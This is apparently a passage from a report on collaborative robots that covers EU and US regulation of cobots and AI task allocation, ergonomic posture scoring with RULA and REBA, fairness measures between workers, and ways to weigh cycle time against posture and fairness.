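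The European Union's regulation requires a "supervisory function" only for autonomous mobile machinery, such as an arm on a self-driving base, and only where relevant. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position remotely, all of which are action overrides. The regulation has no equivalent requirement for a cobot bolted to a bench, and it does not give workers the right to change any machine's goals.

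### Why machinery moved within the AI Act

An AI system in a machine can also come under the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, whose main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product covered by Annex I, or because it has a use listed in Annex III. Both grounds can apply to a cobot, and the 2026 reform treats them differently.

For products in Section A of Annex I, the AI Act's requirements apply alongside the product's own safety law. For products in Section B, the safety law takes over nearly all of them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

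The European Commission must now add the missing requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management and human oversight. They must also reflect its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the corresponding machinery requirements.

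The argument for the move is that two laws would otherwise regulate the same component. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that tracks occupational risks in Europe, gives the example of a vision system that detects people. Its manufacturer would have had to assess the system under the AI Act and then the complete machine, including the system, under the Machinery Regulation. A single assessment should now be enough. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing them, but adds that the effect depends on what the delegated acts contain.

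The amendment appeared at short notice and remained contentious for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation. The trade union federation industriAll Europe fears that some high-impact applications will escape strict oversight and that "algorithmic control" will replace workers' voice. *AI Omnibus deal* (2026), which the digital-rights network EDRi published before the vote to urge lawmakers to reject the reform, argues that machinery law may protect people from physical injury but was not designed to deal with work pace, task allocation, monitoring or a worker's ability to challenge a decision.

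EDRi is right about the gap, but it is smaller than the objection suggests. The Machinery Regulation covers work pace and stress, at least as matters of design, and software that allocates tasks based on workers' behaviour stays under the AI Act through Annex III. The employer's duties are missing, because the list of provisions that the delegated acts must reflect leaves out Article 26, which sets the duties of organisations that use high-risk AI. This matters because even when a manufacturer builds in a means of human oversight, only the employer can give someone the time and authority to use it.

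Another gap is that the planner that weighs time against the operator's posture may not be subject to any high-risk duties. The European Union now defines a safety component more tightly, and systems intended only for performance optimisation, convenience or user assistance do not count as performing a safety function. The planner would probably fall outside this definition unless its failure could endanger someone. If it also treats all operators alike, it would not be high-risk under Annex III either. EDRi warned that the effects on workers' rights become harder to capture once a company describes a system as optimisation or efficiency.

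### A cobot that assigns work by speed

Annex III of the AI Act covers systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and systems that monitor and evaluate workers. Lawmakers included these systems because they can appreciably affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57*. The obligations apply from 2 December 2027.

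In an illustrative case, one robot arm serves two inspectors, one who takes 72 seconds per part and one who takes 96. The software measures their speeds and divides 700 parts in proportion, giving the faster inspector 400 and the slower one 300, so each works for eight hours. The faster inspector has to handle 100 more parts because of their speed, and the slower one may look worse at the next appraisal.

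This system would very likely be high-risk. The European Commission's example of a high-risk system is law-firm software that scores associates on measures such as turnaround time and then assigns work by score. The Commission does not count a parcel tracker as high-risk, because it looks for delivery mistakes and does not evaluate staff. These examples match draft guidelines that the Commission put out for consultation in May 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026) explains that some systems on the Annex III list can claim an exemption if they pose little risk, but not if they profile people, which includes automatically evaluating their performance at work. A cobot that scores inspectors' speed profiles them in this sense.

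According to the law firm's note, the draft does not cover monitoring for health and safety reasons, so a scanner that tracks an inspector to slow the arm should fall outside it. If the company also uses that data in the speed score, it can no longer argue that the draft does not apply.

A simpler rule would send each part to whichever inspector is free. It would produce the same split of 400 and 300, but it would probably fall outside Annex III because it does not evaluate the inspectors and may be too simple to count as AI. The legal test depends on how the software reaches the allocation, so software that falls outside Annex III may still allocate parts unfairly.

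For the version that scores speed, Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to make effective human oversight possible. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, notice when it goes wrong, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system despite evidence against it. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its decisions and stop it. At this station, the overseer would need to see why the next part is going to the faster inspector and be able to send it to the other inspector.

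Article 26 sets the employer's duties:

- **Oversight.** The employer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. A supervisor who has to ask the production manager before changing an allocation arguably lacks the authority.
- **Input data.** Where the employer controls the data, it must be relevant and representative enough for the purpose. If one inspector gets more of the difficult parts, the raw inspection times partly measure the parts.
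- **Monitoring and logs.** The employer must watch how the system performs, and suspend it and inform the provider if it may present a risk. Compliance Kit's *High-Risk AI under Annex III* (2026), a vendor's guide, gives the minimum period for keeping logs as six months.
- **Information.** Benefits Canada notes that the employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before putting the system into service.

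The employer appoints the person who has the right to override, and need not choose either inspector. The right also applies to the system's output, so it is enough that the overseer can redirect individual parts, even without being able to change the rule that favours speed. A factory that wants its operators to influence that rule must include this in its own table of decision rights.

If a model of the system is on the market before 2 December 2027, the obligations apply only once its design changes significantly. The European Union extends this to later units of the same model, so a factory could install one in 2028 and still be exempt.

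The AI Act prohibits emotion recognition in the workplace (Center for Democracy and Technology [CDT], 2025). The ban has applied since February 2025, with an exception for medical and safety reasons. It could affect a designer who wants to allocate work by how tired or stressed each inspector looks. To rely on the exception, a company would have to show that the camera was there for safety, which is difficult if it also uses the camera's readings to decide who gets the next part.

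### The United States, and the right to be consulted

The United States has no federal counterpart to either EU regulation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on machine guarding, and on each employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that could cause death or serious harm. Voluntary industry standards supply most of the detail.

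Federal law also has no special category for software that allocates work. Discrimination law may still apply to the result, for example if scoring by speed disadvantages workers with disabilities. Some states go further. Since 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of their quotas, but the law doesn't cover a factory's inspection line.

Workers' consultation rights differ at least as much. A 1989 EU directive requires employers to consult workers or their representatives on health and safety, including the consequences of introducing new technology. A 2002 directive gives employees of larger firms a right to be informed and consulted about decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially. National law can be stronger. In Germany, for example, an employer can't simply overrule the works council on the introduction of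 equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. In the United States, a private employer generally has to bargain over working conditions if its workers have a union, but workers without one have no general right to be consulted.

Informing workers, as Article 26 requires, is much weaker than consulting them, and even consultation can come too late. industriAll Europe wants workers involved throughout the design and deployment of AI systems. At the Slovenian company, management and the technology department decided to introduce the cobot, and workers joined during testing, after the safety approvals. By then the engineers had settled the arm's speed and path. A factory that wants operators to help choose the ranges in its decision-rights table should consult them before the integrator validates the workstation, because widening a range afterwards may require a new risk assessment.

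## Expressing ergonomics and fairness as measurable goals

A planner can weigh an operator's posture against cycle time only if posture has a numerical score, and the same is true of fairness between operators. What the score measures matters as much as its weight, because a robot whose posture score leaves out fatigue will not reduce fatigue, however high the operator sets the weight.

### Scoring a posture with RULA

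RULA, short for Rapid Upper Limb Assessment, is a one-page method that McAtamney and Corlett published in 1993. An assessor watches someone work, picks out a posture (usually the worst or the most frequent) and estimates the angles of the joints. The Ergonomics Center's *Rapid Upper Limb Assessment (RULA)* (2020) and the *RULA Employee Assessment Worksheet* set out the procedure:

1. **Arm and wrist.** The upper arm scores 1 if it hangs within 20° of vertical, 2 if it is raised to 45°, 3 up to 90° and 4 beyond that. A hunched shoulder or an elbow held out to the side adds a point, and a supported arm takes one off. The forearm scores 1 if the elbow is bent between 60° and 100°, and 2 otherwise. The wrist scores more the further it bends or twists. A table converts these scores into one.
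2. **Neck, trunk and legs.** The neck scores 1 to 3 as it bends forward and 4 if it tilts back. The trunk scores 1 when upright and up to 4 when bent more than 60°. Twisting or leaning sideways adds points, and so do badly supported legs. A second table converts these into one score.
3. **Muscle use and force.** Each half gains 1 point if the person holds the posture for over a minute or repeats the action more than four times a minute. A load of 2 to 10 kg adds 1 point if the person holds it now and then, and 2 if they hold it still or lift it repeatedly.
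4. **Final score.** A third table combines the two halves into a score from 1 to 7. A score of 1 or 2 is acceptable unless the posture lasts or recurs for long periods, 3 or 4 calls for a closer look, 5 or 6 for changes soon, and 7 for changes at once.

The first example of a planner's weights used two handovers at the lifting station, a high one that scored 5 and a low one that scored 3. The table shows how they could get these scores, using illustrative angles and the lookup tables in The Ergonomics Center's *RULA Quick Reference Tables* (2020).

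| | High handover | Low handover |
|---|---|---|
| Upper arm | Raised 60°: 3 | Raised 30°: 2 |
| Forearm | Elbow bent 80°: 1 | Elbow bent 90°: 1 |
| Wrist | Bent 10°: 2; no twist: 1 | Bent 10°: 2; no twist: 1 |
| **Arm and wrist together** | **4** | **3** |
| Neck | Tilted back: 4 | Bent 15° forward: 2 |
| Trunk and legs | Upright: 1; supported: 1 | Upright: 1; supported: 1 |
| **Neck, trunk and legs together** | **5** | **2** |
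| **Final score** | **5** | **3** |

Nothing is added for force, because the cobot holds the part, or for muscle use, because a part arrives less than twice a minute.

The neck accounts for the whole difference in the final score. If the cobot tilted the part so the operator didn't have to look up, the high handover would also score 3, even with the arms still raised 60°. Lowering the arms to 30° would then be easier on the shoulders but would not change the score, so minimising RULA would not lead a planner to lower them.

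Other changes also leave the final score the same. Suppose the cobot offers the part on the right, and a left-handed operator has to reach across the body and twist the trunk to take it. The reach and the twist each add a point in their own rows, but the lookup tables still give the low handover a score of 3.

The assessor's judgement can affect the score more than the posture does. Without the cobot, the worker would hold the 3 kg part. An assessor who classes that load as intermittent adds 1 to each half of the low handover's score, and the final score stays at 3. Classing it as repeated adds 2 to each half and raises the final score to 5. Either classification is defensible at 650 lifts a day but fewer than two a minute, so a factory that compares scores before and after a change should record which one it used.

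REBA (Rapid Entire Body Assessment), published in 2000, works in much the same way but places more emphasis on the legs and on how well the hands can grip the load. The *REBA Employee Assessment Worksheet* labels a score of 1 as negligible risk, 4 to 7 as medium and 11 or more as very high. Loads below about 5 kg add nothing to the score, so the weight of the Slovenian parts would not affect it. With the angles above, both handovers score 1, so raising the posture weight to its maximum would not make a planner that used REBA lower the part. RULA is the better choice for arm work at a bench, and REBA for work that involves bending, kneeling or heavy loads.

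A planner could avoid these steps by using a continuous measure. Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2023), in *Maximising Coefficiency of Human-Robot Handovers through Reinforcement Learning*, rate each joint by its distance from the ends of its range:

comfort = 2 × (distance to the nearer limit) / (full range).

The formula gives 1 in the middle of the range and 0 at either end, and the score changes with every degree. But the middle of the range is not always comfortable. If a shoulder moves from 60° behind the body to 180° overhead (illustrative values), its midpoint is 60° forward. The formula gives that raised arm a 1 and an arm hanging at the side 0.5, whereas RULA, in which lower scores are better, gives the raised arm a 3 and the hanging arm a 1. An integrator who wants a smooth measure should centre it on a comfortable posture.

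### Duration, fatigue and mental strain

RULA and REBA score posture at a single moment, so someone who holds a posture for ten minutes gets the same score as someone who returns to it all day. A time-weighted average over the whole shift accounts for duration but hides short periods of high scores. For example, six hours at a score of 3 and one hour at 7 average about 3.6, which looks harmless. It helps to also report the minutes spent at 5 or above.

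Scoring ergonomics over a whole shift requires sensors because no human assessor can do it. Iodice, De Momi and Ajoudani (2025), in *Intelligent Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration*, estimate the operator's posture from cameras and classify it with OWAS, an older and simpler scheme that covers the back, arms, legs and load. Their system tracks how long a posture lasts, classifies the risk within 0.57 seconds and can then hand a task to the robot. They prefer cameras because wearable sensors, though accurate, get in the way and need charging and calibration for every worker. However, a robot arm or a large part can block a camera's view, and few people like being filmed at work. The 0.57-second delay is short enough for ergonomics but too long for collision protection, because a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.9 m in that time.

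Unlike these two methods, surface electromyography measures how tired the muscles are. Electrodes on the skin pick up the muscle's electrical signal, whose frequency falls as the muscle tires. Other researchers estimate effort instead. For instance, Granata, Faccio and Boschetti (2024), in *Industry 5.0*, divide tasks between worker and cobot according to total time and the energy the worker spends.

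Mental strain is harder to measure. In *Robot Trajectory Adaptation to Optimise the Trade-off* (2022), Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues inferred it from the time between heartbeats, which shortens under strain. Twelve volunteers packed boxes with a cobot in three ten-minute sessions. The arm moved as fast as it could in one session and as smoothly as it could in another. In the third, it slowed when the heart signal suggested strain and sped up when the person relaxed.

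| Robot's behaviour | Boxes per minute | Human errors per box |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1.275 | 0.537 |
| Smoothest | 0.300 | 0.028 |
| Adapted to strain | 1.025 | 0.196 |

If every error spoiled a different box, the fastest robot would produce about 0.59 good boxes a minute and the adaptive one about 0.82. A planner that counted only cycle time would pick the fastest robot and get less usable output. The heart signal indicated significantly less strain with the adaptive robot than with the fastest one, and no significant difference between the adaptive robot and the smoothest. The study tested 12 young volunteers from a research institute, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that those two robots were equally relaxing. Heart rate also rises with physical effort, so the method would be less reliable for someone who lifts parts. A factory in the EU would also have to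 check whether the method falls under the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace.

Comfort depends partly on personal preference. In their handover study, Lagomarsino and colleagues note that some people would rather reach a little further if the robot keeps a distance that feels safe. Joint angles don't measure this preference, so somebody has to ask the operator, or the robot has to learn it from the operator's choices.

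### A workstation with thirteen good designs

Keshvarparast, Berti and colleagues measured posture and fatigue together in *Ergonomic design of Human-Robot collaborative workstation in the Era of Industry 5.0*. They studied the assembly of a bookshelf about 91 cm wide and 91 cm high, which takes 62 tasks. In a laboratory, a 34-year-old man, 174 cm tall, performed the component movements ten times each, some by hand and some with a cobot's help. The researchers used motion sensors to give each movement a REBA score. They estimated fatigue from muscle signals and a model in which fatigue grows almost in proportion to the number of repetitions, from 0% when the worker is rested to 100% when the worker cannot manage another repetition.

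An optimiser then decided which tasks to give the cobot and where to put the cobot, tools and parts. It minimised assembly time, average REBA score and total fatigue, and it never gave the worker a task with a REBA score above 7. It found 13 Pareto-optimal designs, meaning that none of them can improve on one goal without getting worse on another. Six of them are enough to show the pattern:

| Design | Minutes per bookshelf | Average REBA | Fatigue |
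|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no cobot) | 22.3 | 4.47 | 81% |
| 2 | 22.5 | 6.79 | 67% |
| 3 (no cobot) | 23.1 | 4.21 | 81% |
| 5 | 25.1 | 6.56 | 61% |
| 8 | 26.9 | 5.98 | 40% |
| 11 | 30.1 | 5.88 | 25% |

The cobot greatly reduced fatigue but slowed the work, because it moved parts more slowly than the worker did. Average posture was worse in every design with a cobot than in the two without one. Some of this worsening is real, because the cobot takes up space and pushes some parts further away. The rest comes from the averaging. Driving screws is tiring but scores well for posture, so when the cobot takes over the screws, the worker's remaining tasks have a worse average. For example, ten tasks at REBA 3 and ten at REBA 7 average 5. If the cobot takes the ten tasks at REBA 3, the average rises to 7, although the worker has not adopted any new posture. A total weighted by time would not rise when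 the cobot takes over a task.

The fatigue figures also affect how the assembly times should be interpreted. The model adds up fatigue without allowing for recovery. If its figures are taken literally, a worker without a cobot could not finish a second bookshelf before resting, while one using design 11 could finish four. Over a shift with the necessary breaks, the gap in output would be smaller than the assembly times of 22 and 30 minutes suggest, and it might reverse.

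All these figures describe one man's body. A shelf he reaches comfortably might be above the shoulders of someone 155 cm tall, and the optimal design for that person could be quite different.

### Five meanings of fair

Two operators who disagree about whether the work is fairly divided may simply be measuring different things. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Meaning | What to measure | How it can go wrong |
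|---|---|---|
| Equal time | Hours each person spends at the station | Two inspectors each work eight hours, but one handles 400 parts and the other 300 |
| Equal physical load | Kilograms each person lifts | The same 500 kg is easy for one worker and exhausting for another |
| Equal load relative to capacity | Kilograms lifted, divided by what that person can sustain | The stronger worker lifts more for the same pay |
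| Equal access to good tasks | Share of hours spent on tasks the person values, including training | Everyone gets the same share of inspection work, but some would rather do something else |
| Equal fit | Best posture score each person can reach with the settings available | The station suits most operators, but a wheelchair user can't reach the part |

Equal fit needs its own measure because operators' adjustments may not achieve it. The decision-rights table let operators set the handover height between 95 and 115 cm, which is too high for someone who works seated with their elbows at 70 cm. *An ergonomic zone polyhedral representation-based mathematical program to prevent work-Related musculoskeletal risks* presents a method that calculates where to place a product for each worker, based on the worker's body measurements, habits and task. In virtual-reality tests, the calculated positions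 lowered REBA scores significantly, but less so for large products, whose work points are too far apart for one position to suit them all.

For the loads themselves, three formulas cover most needs. Let Lᵢ be worker i's load in a day and cᵢ the load that worker can sustain:

- gap between workers: G = largest Lᵢ − smallest Lᵢ
- worst-off worker's relative load: W = largest value of Lᵢ / cᵢ
- cumulative load over a week: Cᵢ = Lᵢ(Monday) + … + Lᵢ(Friday)

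Suppose two workers, Ana and Bojan, have to lift 1,000 kg a day between them. Ana can sustain 1,000 kg a day and Bojan, who has a bad shoulder, 600 kg. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

| Ana / Bojan | Gap G | Ana's relative load | Bojan's relative load | Worst-off W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 / 500 kg | 0 kg | 50% | 83% | 83% |
| 625 / 375 kg | 250 kg | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

A planner that minimises the gap chooses the first split, and one that protects the worst-off worker chooses the second. Both calculate correctly, so the factory has to decide whether fairness means equal work or equal strain. For physical load, there is a good case for equal strain, because strain injures people.

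Measuring the gap in relative terms would make the formulas agree here, but minimising that gap can rule out a change that helps one worker without harming the other. Suppose a second lifting aid can take over 200 kg of Ana's share and none of Bojan's. Ana's relative load falls to 42.5% and Bojan's stays at 62.5%, so the gap grows from zero to 20 percentage points. A planner that minimises the gap would leave the lifting aid switched off. One that minimises the worst-off worker's load would score both options equally, and a tie-break in favour of the next worst-off worker would make it switch the aid on.

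Abdous, Delorme and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective collaborative assembly line design problem*, use a worst-off formula to choose equipment for assembly lines. They estimate how much muscle capacity remains at each station after one work cycle:

F = 1 − (1 − e^(−I)) × e^(−R × rest time).

I is the load added up over the working time, divided by the worker's maximum strength and multiplied by a factor for how quickly that worker tires. R is the rate of recovery. The optimiser maximises the lowest F on the line. As an illustration, if I = 0.1 and the worker rests long enough to recover half the loss, 95% of capacity remains. A worker with half the strength doing the same job has I = 0.2 and keeps 91%, a small difference that may build up over hundreds of cycles. Abdous and colleagues assume average workers throughout, because designers rarely know who will work on a line. Their method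 therefore protects whoever works at the hardest station, even if another worker is closer to injury.

Using workers' real capacities would be more accurate, but it requires information about their health, and allocating work by personal traits can trigger the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A simpler approach is to let workers set their own daily maximum without giving a reason.

The period over which fairness is measured also matters. If Ana and Bojan split the heavy lifts 70/30 and swap places every day, their five-day totals are 54% and 46%. This rota would score as unfair on any single day but nearly fair over the week. Swapping every Monday instead would make their totals equal over two weeks. But if half of each day's strain carries over to the next (another illustrative assumption), five heavy days in a row raise the accumulated strain to 136 units, compared with a peak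 of 111 with daily swaps. A weekly total therefore needs to be combined with a daily maximum.

### Sharing out a robot's help

When one robot serves several people, its designers can guarantee everyone a minimum share of its help. Claure, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, tested this with an online version of the game Tetris. Pairs of players worked towards a joint score, and an algorithm decided who would place the next seven blocks. It did not know at the start who was better. It estimated each player's skill from past scores, with a bonus for players it had seen less of, and favoured the higher estimate. The fairness constraint reserved some turns in advance:

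- With a 25% minimum, each player got one turn in every four, and the algorithm allocated the other two.
- With a 33% minimum, each player got one turn in every three, and the algorithm allocated the third.
- With a 50% minimum, the players alternated.

Each of the 282 participants played in one of these three conditions. Among the weaker players in each pair, those with a 33% minimum trusted the system significantly more than those with 25%. Trust was also higher at 50% than at 25%, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.061). The researchers had expected fairer rules to lower team scores, but the scores did not differ significantly, and the median was higher under the fairer rules. Weaker players scored less per turn when they had fewer turns, possibly because they stopped trying.

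Fairness ratings did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Some players thought it was right for the better player to get more turns, but one who understood this reasoning still felt it was unfair. The 25% condition was the only one in which weaker players rated their own treatment as significantly less fair than stronger players did, at 3.97 against 4.82 on a seven-point scale.

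A guaranteed minimum is attractive for a factory because operators can understand it and check it by counting. The Tetris result offers only modest support for it, because the sessions were short, the participants were paid a dollar, and the task involved no physical strain. Sharing turns at Tetris also differs from sharing a cobot's help, since a turn lets a player contribute while a lift relieves a worker of effort. An efficient Tetris algorithm favours the stronger player, but at a lifting station the weaker worker should perhaps get more than an equal share of the help.

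Several researchers have tried to write fairness formulas for teams of people and robots. *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (2022) describes an equality-of-workload measure that compares how many subtasks the robot and the person each complete. This is an odd target for a factory, since it isn't unfair to anyone if the cobot does more of the work. *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams* (2022) distinguishes between giving teammates equal numbers of subtasks and requiring equal effort from them. When robots and a person cleared balls from a table together, the person went to the closest ball under the equal-effort rule. In a small experiment, participants preferred teams that followed either rule to teams that followed neither.

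Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, included what people are good at and what they like. For two workers, they multiply the number of tasks each person gets by that person's skill at them, subtract one total from the other and divide by the average number of tasks per person. They do the same for preference, and the unfairness score is

F = |skill difference + preference difference| / 2.

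The two differences can cancel out because the formula adds them before taking the absolute value. If Ana gets the tasks she is best at (+0.4) and Bojan gets the tasks he likes (−0.4), F is zero. That could be a reasonable exchange, but only if both of them agree that it is.

Chang and colleagues ran the measure on 500,000 simulated teams. A robot that aimed for fairness beat one that aimed for efficiency by more than 0.6 on the fairness score in only about 7,000 of them (1.4%). When six people decorated virtual cookies with what they believed was a human teammate, the results showed that the formula might not match what a team member feels is fair. A revised version based on equity did better with seven people. Samples this small can reveal problems with a formula, but they aren't enough to show that the revised version works. Earlier work had found that fairness based on skill matched the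 judgement of outside observers, so a supervisor and an operator may disagree about whether the same allocation is fair. *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) adds that people's judgements can shift during a task, which is a reason to ask operators more than once.

### Do people want fairness or efficiency?

Experiments on joint action suggest that people often put efficiency first. In *Rationality in Joint Action* (Török, Pomiechowska and colleagues, 2019), pairs moved an object across a touch screen, one partner after the other, and chose between paths of different lengths. Participants tended to choose the path that took the least total effort for the pair, even when one of the two had to do more, rather than simply saving themselves or their partner effort.

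Lagomarsino and colleagues built their handover robot on this principle. Its score gives equal weight to the person's mental comfort, the person's posture and the robot's energy use. The researchers included energy partly because wasteful movements tend to look awkward and feel unpleasant. The robot met the preferences of most of the 12 people who tried it. In a factory, though, equal weights would let a saving in electricity make up for a worse posture, which few operators would agree to if asked directly.

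*Effort-based decision making in joint action* (Székely, Butterfill and Michael, 2024) starts from the finding that people often match their effort to their partner's, and reports evidence that they do so out of a sense of fairness. *Dyads use heuristics to minimise time costs during joint action* (Azaad and Sebanz) points out that in earlier experiments the path that took less effort also took less time, so pairs who chose it may only have wanted to finish sooner.

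Even if people put efficiency first, the extra effort in these tasks is only a slightly longer hand movement. Someone who accepts this effort for a partner has not agreed to do 70% of the heavy lifts for a year. It seems reasonable to let the robot maximise joint efficiency within a single handover and to apply the fairness formulas to the totals over days and weeks.

### Choosing between three settings

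Once each goal has a number, the planner still needs a rule for combining the numbers. In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, a workstation has three possible settings, all within the safety limits.

| Setting | Cycle time | RULA | Split of heavy lifts between two workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 s | 5 | 70/30 |
| B | 44 s | 4 | 60/40 |
| C | 50 s | 3 | 50/50 |

Seconds and posture points can't be added together, so the planner first converts each goal to a scale from 0 (the best of the three) to 1 (the worst):

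scaled value = (value − best) / (worst − best).

B's cycle time becomes (44 − 40) / (50 − 40) = 0.4. The fairness value is the gap between the two workers' shares, which is 40 percentage points for A, 20 for B and 0 for C. The scaled values for time, posture and fairness are therefore 0, 1 and 1 for A; 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 for B; and 1, 0 and 0 for C. The planner takes a weighted sum of these, as it did for the two handovers, and chooses the option with the lowest total.

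| Weights (time / posture / fairness) | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 | **0.40** | 0.44 | 0.60 | A |
| 0.5 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.50 | **0.45** | 0.50 | B |
| 0.4 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.46 | **0.40** | C |

Reducing the time weight from 0.6 to 0.4 moves the station from one extreme, setting A, to the other, setting C, and cuts output in an eight-hour shift by 20%, from 720 parts to 576. The compromise setting scores best only when the time weight is between about 0.45 and 0.56. Shifting weight from posture to fairness has no effect because the two goals have the same scaled values in every setting. Whoever chooses the weights needs to see the resulting cycle time, posture and split of lifts, because these effects can't be predicted from the weights alone.

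The scaling also affects the choice. If the integrator adds a setting D that takes 60 s and is otherwise identical to C, nobody would want it, but it stretches the time scale, so that B's time becomes 0.2 and C's 0.5. With weights of 0.6/0.2/0.2, the totals become 0.40 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.30 for C, which moves the choice from A to C. The integrator can prevent this by fixing both ends of each scale in advance, for example at the fastest and slowest cycle times the factory would accept.

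Scaling also gives every RULA point equal value, although a drop from 5 to 4 takes the station out of the "change soon" band and a drop from 4 to 3 leaves it in the same band. Rotating the two workers may be a cheaper way to make the work fair than slowing the robot. If they swap places every day, the weekly gap falls from 40 points to 8 in setting A and from 20 to 4 in setting B. On the original fairness scale, the middle set of weights then gives A 0.30, B 0.35 and C 0.50, so A wins with the lowest score.

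### Compromises that no weights can reach

Suppose setting B took 46 s instead of 44. It would still be a sensible compromise, faster than C and better than A on posture and fairness. Its scaled time would be 0.6, and with a time weight of w its total would be

0.6w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.1w.

A's total is 1 − w and C's is w, and at least one of these is always 0.5 or less. B therefore loses at every positive time weight. If an operator moved the slider from one end to the other, the station would switch directly from A to C.

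A weighted sum of the goals never selects a compromise setting B if a mixture of two other settings would beat B on every goal, even if the planner can't run that mixture. If the average of the two settings' weighted totals is lower than B's total, at least one of them must also have a lower total than B. On a graph of the goals, B lies on a stretch of the trade-off curve that bulges towards the corner where every goal is at its worst, and a weighted sum skips the whole stretch.

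In the bookshelf workstation, design 5 can never be chosen by weighting time, posture and fatigue, because a mixture of 70% design 2 and 30% design 8 is better on all three. The mixture would take 23.8 minutes, with an average REBA posture score of 6.55 and 59% fatigue, compared with 25.1 minutes, 6.56 and 61% for design 5. Keshvarparast and colleagues do arrive at design 5 when they use thresholds. They rule out any design slower than 26 minutes or above 70% fatigue, then choose the one with the best posture from those that remain.

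Thresholds can reach any Pareto-optimal setting, and people find them easier to discuss than weights. Operators can argue about a rule such as "Nobody does more than 60% of the heavy lifts." In the three-setting example, that rule and a maximum cycle time of 48 s leave only B, whether it takes 44 s or 46 s. But with thresholds, small differences can determine which design is chosen. If the bookshelf factory allowed 26.4 minutes instead of 26, the same procedure would choose design 6, with a REBA of 5.91 and 65% fatigue. At 27 minutes, it would still choose design 6 over design 8 because of a difference of 0.07 in REBA, even though design 8 reduces fatigue to 40%.

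Another method applies the worst-off formula to goals instead of workers, choosing the setting whose worst scaled value is lowest. A and C each have a scaled value of 1, while the slower B has none above 0.6, so B is the choice.

A strict priority order ranks the goals and uses a lower one only to break ties on a higher one. The planner chooses A if time comes first and C if posture or fairness does. It never chooses B, because no gain in a lower goal can justify even a tiny loss in a higher one. For the bookshelf, putting posture first leads to design 3, which has the lowest average REBA but no cobot, and leaves the worker at 81% fatigue. Strict priority suits safety limits, but among ordinary objectives it makes sense only with a tolerance that treats two designs as tied when their posture scores differ by less than an assessor could reliably detect.

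For most workstations, a combination of these rules will work better than any one alone. Thresholds can cap each worker's relative load and the time spent in poor postures, and a weighted sum can rank the remaining settings. The weight the operator sets then affects only the choice among settings that everyone has agreed are tolerable, so a sudden jump from one setting to another does less harm.

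## Giving operators a way to change the robot's goals

Few operators think in weights and thresholds. The person at the lifting station knows that the part arrives too high or that the arm comes uncomfortably close, so the station needs a control that converts this into a number the planner can use. The table compares seven such controls, none of which can loosen a safety limit.

| Means | What the operator must understand | What the robot can infer | How it goes wrong |
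|---|---|---|---|
| Sliders for weights | How a weight affects time, posture and fairness | The trade-off the operator wants, if they set it knowingly | Nothing happens for half the slider, then the behaviour jumps |
| Menu of a few Pareto-optimal settings | The consequences listed beside each setting | Which of the listed trade-offs the operator prefers | The setting the operator wants is not on the menu |
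| Pairwise comparison | Which of two tries felt better | A ranking that extends to settings nobody has tried | It takes many tries, and the last ones all feel the same |
| Marking zones to avoid | Where the arm travels | Where the arm is unwelcome, but not where it should go | The arm takes a detour that is worse |
| Hand guiding | How to move the arm | One exact position | The robot does not learn the reason, so it cannot adapt the position to another part |
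| Choosing the division of tasks | How long each task takes and how tiring it is | Who should do what for now | A popular choice makes the station very slow |
| Spoken or written instructions | How to be specific | Potentially any goal, and the reason for it | The language model misreads the instruction and acts on it anyway |

### Sliders and menus

Sliders are easy to build because they show numbers the planner already uses. In the earlier example, the handover switched from high to low at a posture weight of 1.5, so a slider for that weight has only two effective settings. The station can make the slider's effect clearer by showing the predicted cycle time, posture score and handover height while the operator moves it.

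Not everyone wants this much control. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives* (Fant-Male and Pieters, 2025) describes an experiment on a robot's speed and its distance from the user. People experienced with such robots were happy to adjust these values by hand, while novices preferred the system to choose them. New operators should therefore start with tested defaults instead of having to set the values themselves.

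A menu is easier to use than sliders because operators choose between outcomes. The entry for setting B in the earlier example might read "44 seconds per part, posture score 4, heavy lifts split 60/40". The integrator can also test every entry before operators see it, which is impossible for every combination of positions on three sliders.

Somebody still has to decide which settings go on the menu. Heidari, Rojas Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Efficient Interactive Multi-Objective Optimization Using ParEGO*, argue that setting weights in advance takes more knowledge of the possible outcomes than people usually have, while calculating every good compromise wastes effort on ones nobody wants. One of their methods builds the menu in rounds:

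1. The program tests a spread of settings and shows the person the Pareto-optimal ones.
2. The person picks a favourite.
3. The program takes the weights behind that favourite, multiplies each by a random factor close to 1, and rescales them so that they add up to 1.
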